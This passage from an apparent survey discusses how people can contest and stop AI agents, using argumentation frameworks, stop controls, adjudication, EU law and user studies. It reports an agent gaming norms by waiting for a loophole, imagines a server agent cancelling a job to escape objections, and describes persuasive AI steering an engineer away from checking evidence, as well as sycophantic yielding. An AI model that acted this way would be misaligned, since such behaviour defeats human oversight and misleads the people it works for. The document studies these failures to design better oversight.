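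1. It turns the situation into facts, such as "the taxi has stopped on the road".
2. For each norm, it collects the stakeholders' arguments that apply to those facts.
3. It combines the arguments in one graph and computes the grounded extension. If the norm is undecided, a ranking of the stakeholders can break the tie. If it is still undecided, the norm doesn't apply.
4. If the norm stands and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

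In the thesis's example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police argue that the exception doesn't apply when there is parking nearby. The police's argument reinstates the norm, so a taxi that stops on the road commits a violation.

The agent learns separate estimates of future reward and future violations. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the most rewarding of those. Stopping at once for a passenger would earn 100 points and driving to the parking space at 70 km/h would earn 80, but each would involve one violation. Driving there at 50 km/h would earn 60 with no violations, so the agent does that. In this version, no reward is large enough to justify an avoidable violation, which is how a legal hold should work.

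However, the arguments control only the training signal. After training, the designers can remove the stakeholder models, which keeps their contents confidential but leaves an engineer with no graph to change. Because the agent encountered such changes in training, an operator can still switch an existing norm on or off for the next step without giving a reason. Adding a new norm requires retraining the agent, so if the designers didn't think of legal holds, the engineer's objection can't take effect without retraining.

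An agent that learns from violations also has to commit some, which is acceptable in a simulation but not with a company's disks. Alcaraz tested the system on taxis in a 10-by-10 grid, with three norms and two stakeholders. The agent quickly learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. In a variant with no penalty for waiting before a pickup, it waited until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. A server agent could similarly cancel the half-yearly job so that nobody could object that the server still had one.

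### Stopping the agent without winning the argument

*A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) describes the two parties to a persuasion dialogue as "in full control of the outcome". If a person had to win the argument to stop the agent, a stubborn agent could carry on.

There are good reasons to let people stop an agent without arguing with it. The PocketOS agent's nine-second run was too short for any dialogue, and an engineer can't cite a confidential legal hold in an argument. Most importantly, the agent's judgement may be faulty. An agent that trusts its logs too much will probably also put too much trust in the replies it bases on them.

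Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Claude may express disagreement, but it shouldn't resist a legitimate instruction to stop. This is one developer's position, and training a model to comply doesn't guarantee that it will. A stop control should therefore work even if the model doesn't comply, for example by cutting off the agent's access to the server.

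People can also misuse an override or be wrong to use it. But a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion, so stopping should be easier than deleting. Anyone responsible for the server should be able to stop the shutdown without giving a reason, and whoever wants to resume it should have to answer the objection. The operator of π-NoCCHIO can switch norms off as easily as on. Alcaraz warns that an attacker could exploit this, and suggests protecting the most sensitive norms from editing.

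Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, so a stop command should put the agent in a safe state that its designers defined in advance. Once the server is safe, the system can ask the engineer for a reason.

### Letting a third party decide

After a stop, someone still has to decide whether the company can retire the server. Prakken adds a neutral adjudicator to the persuasion dialogue, as in a court. In the argumentation phase, the two sides argue, and the adjudicator rules on which evidence is admissible and who must support a disputed statement. In the decision phase, only the adjudicator speaks, and they can decide against an argument only by putting forward another one.

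The model separates two burdens of proof. The burden of production determines who has to offer evidence when someone disputes a statement, and the burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is balanced. A company could give the agent the burden of persuasion for "nobody needs this server", so the server would stay on if the evidence were balanced. The company could still require the engineer to offer some evidence of the half-yearly report.

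In Prakken's example, a plaintiff demands 500 euros under a sales contract. The defendant claims to have been insane at the time, which could make the contract invalid. The plaintiff replies that nobody could have known, because the defendant looked normal. The defendant doesn't refute this, but the judge does, by pointing out that the plaintiff could have checked the court's register, and the plaintiff loses. Similarly, if the agent claims that nobody needs the server, a manager could reject the claim because the agent never asked the finance team, even if the engineer hadn't thought of that.

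Neither side can dispute the adjudicator's rulings on evidence and the burden of production, so a bad ruling stands. If the engineer concedes, the adjudicator must end the dispute in the agent's favour. It should still be able to block an irreversible action, because the data may matter to people who took no part in the dialogue. The adjudicator should also be independent of the agent, because a second copy of the same language model would probably share the agent's mistakes.

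### Legal rights to contest a decision

European law gives people some rights to challenge automated decisions, but these cover only a small part of what agents do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, it must offer human intervention and let the person give their point of view and "contest the decision" (quoted in Leofante et al.). Article 22 would usually cover an automatic loan refusal but not a server shutdown.

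Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee systems the Act classifies as high-risk while those systems are in use. People must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, and the article doesn't require them to win an argument first.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. They must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't itself entitle the person to have the decision changed. It also excludes systems for critical infrastructure, the high-risk category that a server agent would be most likely to fall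 into.

The Act's original timetable applied both articles from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 relies on the same classification of high-risk systems, so a postponement would probably limit its effect too. To know whether these articles bind it in December 2026, a company would need to check whether the 2024 timetable has changed. Article 22 of the GDPR applies regardless of that timetable.

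## Whether people find the faulty step and hold to a sound objection

To correct the shutdown, an engineer has to notice which step is wrong and maintain their objection when the agent answers it. The agent also has to accept good objections and reject bad ones. Researchers have tested these abilities separately, mostly on puzzles and quiz questions.

### Argument graphs and plain text

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether drawing an argument as a graph helps people notice that it is wrong. The system turns a language model's reasoning into a graph whose lines show which points support or object to others. Readers see a short version of each point, can hover over it for the full text, and can collapse branches. A comparison group read the same content as text with headings and bullet points.

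Each of the 204 participants saw one format and one kind of puzzle. Those given verbal puzzles had, for example, to work out from a list of timed activities when somebody could have gone to the park. Those given visual puzzles had to choose the picture that completes a pattern. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an answer, read the model's reasoning and then gave a final answer. The reasoning was wrong for five of the questions, one easy and four hard.

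| Graph compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong reasoning | 14 points less often | No significant difference |
| Answered correctly despite wrong reasoning | 13 points more often | 23 points less often |
| Rejected correct reasoning | No significant difference | 19 points more often |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Time per question | No significant difference | 28 seconds, against 37 with text |

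On hard verbal questions, the graph made participants 20 points less likely to follow wrong reasoning and 18 points more likely to answer correctly. The graph made no reliable difference on easy ones, but each participant saw only one easy question with wrong reasoning, so this is weak evidence.

People preferred the format that helped them less. With verbal puzzles, they found the graph more work and less satisfying. One participant complained that after seeing a mistake, "I didn't trust the AI to give me a correct answer", which seems reasonable. A company that chose its interface by asking users which they liked would probably choose the less helpful one.

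The benefit may also depend on the reader. In an exploratory analysis of the verbal puzzles, the graph reduced over-trust among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but made no reliable difference for the others. Across both kinds of puzzle, the graph also made people who enjoy such thinking more likely to reject correct reasoning. An engineer who enjoys effortful thinking might therefore use a graph to stop more mistaken shutdowns, but also stop more correct ones.

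Wang and colleagues think the graph failed on visual puzzles because it described shapes in words, which participants had to match to the pictures. The argument for shutting down a server is mostly verbal, so a graph should suit it. But if the agent's evidence is a traffic chart, the agent should mark the quiet period on the chart itself.

Participants in this study could change only their own answers. They couldn't edit the argument and have the system recompute the result, a feature Wang and colleagues leave to future work. The puzzles also contained all the information needed to catch the errors, whereas an engineer has to know about the half-yearly report from another source.

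### Locating a planted error

Noticing that an answer is wrong is easier than finding the faulty step. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and the researchers had planted errors such as wrong calculations, missing steps or mixed-up units.

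Students who read ordinary text found the exact faulty step 66% of the time, compared with 85% for students who saw an interactive graph. Both groups took about a minute per solution. Much of the gain may not have come from the graph, because students who saw highlighted text one step at a time found the faulty step 79% of the time. There were no statistically significant differences among the interactive formats in how well students judged whether a solution was correct. A company could therefore probably get much of the benefit by showing the agent's argument one step at a time and highlighting the facts that each step uses.

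These rates probably overstate how often people would find an agent's errors. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who marked every one as wrong would have scored 90% on that part of the task, higher than any group's average. Guessing the exact step is harder, but people who keep finding errors have reason to keep looking. An engineer who has approved 50 sensible commands has much less reason to look, which may be why refusals became rarer over a session in Anthropic's experiment.

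After finding the faulty step, the person still has to get the model to correct it. In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a familiar failure in which a user points out a mistake, the model agrees, and it then makes similar errors again. Their method lets the user edit the faulty step directly and keep the sound ones, then steers the model with a prompt distilled from the edited reasoning. On science and mathematics tasks, it improved the correction success rate by over 25% and used about 40% fewer tokens than the baseline methods. The result supports direct editing, but it doesn't show how often people choose the right step to edit.

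Older research asked whether drawing argument maps makes people better at reasoning. Van den Braak and colleagues reviewed tests of four mapping programs in the workshop volume *CMNA VI* (edited by Grasso, Kibble and Reed, 2006). Most of the results favoured maps, but few of the experiments could show that the maps were the cause. In the most reliable one, 60 students used a table, a graph or plain text to organise evidence about an unsolved scientific question, and results did not differ significantly between the formats. In another, law students who had used mapping software scored 5.15 on a practice exam and the others scored 4.50, but this difference wasn't significant either, and the students had chosen their own groups. An engineer may therefore find a fault more easily in a map than in text without becoming better at finding faults elsewhere.

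### Whether people judge arguments as the semantics do

An engineer who finds the fault and sees the verdict may still disagree with the system about which arguments stand. Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 2010 with two small frameworks. The first was a simple case of reinstatement, and Polberg and Hunter accept in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) that people did restore the original argument.

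The second has the same structure as the case of two conflicting records about where the half-yearly job went, in which preferred semantics accepts the shutdown and grounded semantics leaves it undecided. According to Cramer and Guillaume's *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), preferred semantics predicted people's judgements better than grounded semantics here, but Rahwan and colleagues' frameworks were not enough to distinguish preferred semantics from several alternatives, including CF2.

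Cramer and Guillaume therefore tested 12 frameworks. *SCF2* (2019) reports that grounded semantics and CF2 both predicted people's judgements better than preferred semantics did. Of 49 participants, 22 marked an argument as undecided whenever there was a reason for doubt. Most of the other 27 agreed with CF2 on 11 of the 12 frameworks. The two studies are compatible, since CF2 also accepts the shutdown when the records disagree about where the job went.

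Many people would therefore expect the agent to delay a disputed shutdown. If it goes ahead because its argument is in one preferred extension, they may think it has ignored the objection. Using grounded semantics for irreversible actions would avoid some of these misunderstandings.

Polberg and Hunter doubt that results from short, artificial dialogues carry over to complex ones. In their own study, participants' prior knowledge affected their judgements. This is useful when an engineer knows about a half-yearly report that isn't in the graph, but an engineer may also reject a verdict for reasons that aren't in the system. The system should ask for the missing reason before it treats the disagreement as an error in the engineer's logic.

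### When the agent argues back

People often abandon correct answers when an AI system argues against them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to defend.

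In the first experiment, one group of 37 students talked with an assistant that argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Whenever it disagreed with a student, the student's own answer was correct and confident. In the first conversation, 56% of these students gave up the right answer. They learned the correct answer after each conversation, and by the fourth, only 35% gave up the right answer. The group was small, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that an engineer who is sure of a sound objection may still drop it if they can't prove it on the spot.

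Across the experiments, participants who received such feedback followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. People couldn't tell from the conversations alone which assistant to trust. Engineers often lack such feedback too, because it may take months for anyone to discover that a deleted server mattered. A company could give them faster feedback by checking the agent's factual claims against company records and showing the results during the dialogue.

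An agent could also choose its arguments to suit the person. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a system that predicts which arguments a user believes and which concerns matter to them. It simulates many ways the dialogue could continue and picks the move that scores best. In a study with human participants, the system was more persuasive than a baseline that ignored the user's beliefs and concerns.

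The system uses a graph of arguments and attacks, but it does not use Dung's semantics to predict whether the user will agree. Hadoux and colleagues wanted to model how people are likely to react, whether or not the reaction is rational. An agent designed this way could learn that the engineer worries about the budget and talk only about the $50 a month. Everything it said might be true, yet the engineer would never think about whether the log was complete.

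Even without such a model of the user, current AI systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. In conversations about UK policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did. In another experiment, it raised more money for a charity than professional canvassers did.

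The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated with people's sense that their partner had made things up.

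The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That makes it somewhat less worrying in politics, but an engineer who is persuaded for only five minutes may approve an irreversible deletion.

A protocol can help by limiting how much the agent says. If the agent may give only one short argument per turn, the engineer has fewer claims to check and can ask "why" about each. But the limited AI still persuaded people as well as coached debaters did. In the PERSUASIO debates, readers also found the models more persuasive than the students, even with a limit of five sentences per turn.

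Other features of a protocol may also give the agent an advantage. The commitment store shows the agent what the engineer has conceded, and the engineer's questions show it what they don't know. Some automated persuasion systems make users choose replies from a menu, so the engineer couldn't say "the log was off" unless the menu included it. A protocol should therefore accept objections in the engineer's own words.

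Having a second system argue the other side may help more. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. In one group, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In another, a single copy argued for one answer and responded to questions, and accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

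The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, and 58% is not far above guessing between two answers. A second system can also miss the flaw, especially in an obfuscated argument. Still, the one-sided version, which resembles an ordinary conversation with an agent that defends its plan, didn't help at all. Combining independent votes from several people who had read the debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, while letting people discuss the debate did not help. Before deleting something important, a company could ask several engineers to judge the decision separately.

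### When the objection is wrong

The opposite failure is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Suppose the agent wants to keep a server because it runs a job every six months, and an engineer mistakenly insists that the job has moved. If the agent gives in and deletes the disks, the dialogue has turned a correct decision into a harmful one.

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by challenging a model's answer and seeing whether it changes. *FIGS* (2026) describes a widely used test, SycEval, with four levels of challenge. The user first contradicts the answer, then also claims expertise, then adds a justification and finally cites an invented source. SycEval counts any change in correctness as sycophancy, which it calls "regressive" if the answer goes from right to wrong and "progressive" if it goes from wrong to right. *FIGS* objects that this groups giving in to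 pressure with accepting a valid correction.

For correcting agents, the distinction in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) is more useful. It measures two rates:

- *Unsupported yielding:* how often a model abandons a right answer when the user pushes back without new information.
- *Rational updating:* how often a model corrects a wrong answer when the user supplies relevant evidence.

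Training a model to resist pressure can also make it worse at accepting evidence, as the paper's title warns. A company that tests only whether its agent resists pressure could end up with one that ignores a real gap in the log.

Some models give in much more often than others. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a user tells the model that its answer seems wrong and asks whether it is sure. On questions with right answers, Claude 3.5, a model from 2024, changed its answer 39% of the time when it answered directly and 44% when it reasoned step by step. OpenAI's o3-mini almost never changed its answer. These rates include changes from wrong to right, so they don't measure how often a model gave up a correct answer.

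Recent studies disagree about whether challenging a model without giving evidence helps. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't get them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that an uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct itself if it has enough space to reason before answering. Differences in reply length may explain the disagreement. An agent should at least have space to recheck its argument before it responds to an objection.

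The wording of a challenge also affects how often models give in. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 11 versions, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately, and models gave in more often to the more aggressive ones. An argumentation system could reduce this effect by rewriting the objection as a plain claim before passing it to the agent, provided the engineer confirms that the meaning is the same.

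A wrong objection is especially harmful when it comes with a plausible reason. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a user's wrong suggestion to probability problems. Every model configuration did worse with misleading suggestions, and the most harmful version included another model's genuine but mistaken justification. An argumentation dialogue asks objectors for this kind of reason, so requiring a reason won't filter out bad objections.

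The agent should check the reason against the company's records where it can. How much support an objection needs should also depend on what it would make the agent do. An unsupported claim can justify postponing a deletion but should never justify starting one. Computing the verdict doesn't stop the agent from giving in to a bad objection if a language model scores the objections, because the model can score the bad one too highly.

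### A study of the whole channel

None of these experiments follows an objection from a person's first doubt to the agent's final command. Vasileiou and colleagues want evaluations to check whether corrections propagate properly. One could test this with engineers and a simulated company that has its own servers, logs, tickets and schedules. An agent would propose changes and run its commands on the simulated machines.

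Most of the agent's decisions should be right, since people who expect constant errors are unusually watchful. Each engineer might review ten decisions, one of which contains a planted fault. The faults should include a false premise, an unstated premise, a prohibition and an exception to a rule. The evidence for some faults should be in the company's records, and for others only in a briefing the engineer reads beforehand, to imitate what people know about their own systems.

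The study should vary the argument's format separately from how the objection takes effect. Of the engineers who see arguments, half would read text and half would see a graph with the same content. Within each half, a program would compute the verdict for some engineers, and the language model would reconsider the decision for the others. A fifth group would check the proposed changes without seeing any argument, to show whether reading arguments saves time.

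The researchers would also need to control the agent's replies. When an engineer objects to a real fault, the agent would concede half the time and otherwise defend the faulty step with a plausible reply of fixed length. The researchers would count how many engineers keep to their objection. When an engineer objects to a sound step, the agent would give the correct answer, and the researchers would count how many engineers withdraw the objection. An interface that makes people stubborn could do well on the first count and badly on the second.

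Engineers may not make enough wrong objections to test the agent properly, so the researchers should also send it scripted objections, both sound and unsound, with and without supporting evidence. Each should have a polite and an aggressive version. This would measure, on the same decisions, how often the agent changes its position for good reason and how often it gives in without one.

For every case, the researchers should record:

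- whether the engineer objected to the faulty step, and how long it took to find
- whether the system recorded the objection correctly
- whether the engineer kept to it after the agent's reply
- which command finally reached the server
- whether the agent repeated the mistake on a similar server later

The main result should be how often the server ends up in the right state. The test should include servers that nobody needs and that should be shut down, because otherwise an agent that never did anything would get a perfect score. The researchers should take the final command from the server's records, not the agent's reply.

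With one fault per engineer, about 150 engineers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correction rate from 60% to 75%. Five groups would need about 750 engineers, which would be expensive. A pilot could use fewer engineers and give them more faults each, but it would probably overestimate how many faults engineers find in ordinary work.

Measuring every stage matters because small losses multiply. Suppose engineers find 80% of the faults and hold to 70% of their objections after the agent replies. If the system records 90% of the remaining objections correctly and the agent acts on 90% of those, the dialogue corrects only 45% of the faults. Improving the solver could do little here, but if engineers held to every sound objection, the dialogue would correct 65%.
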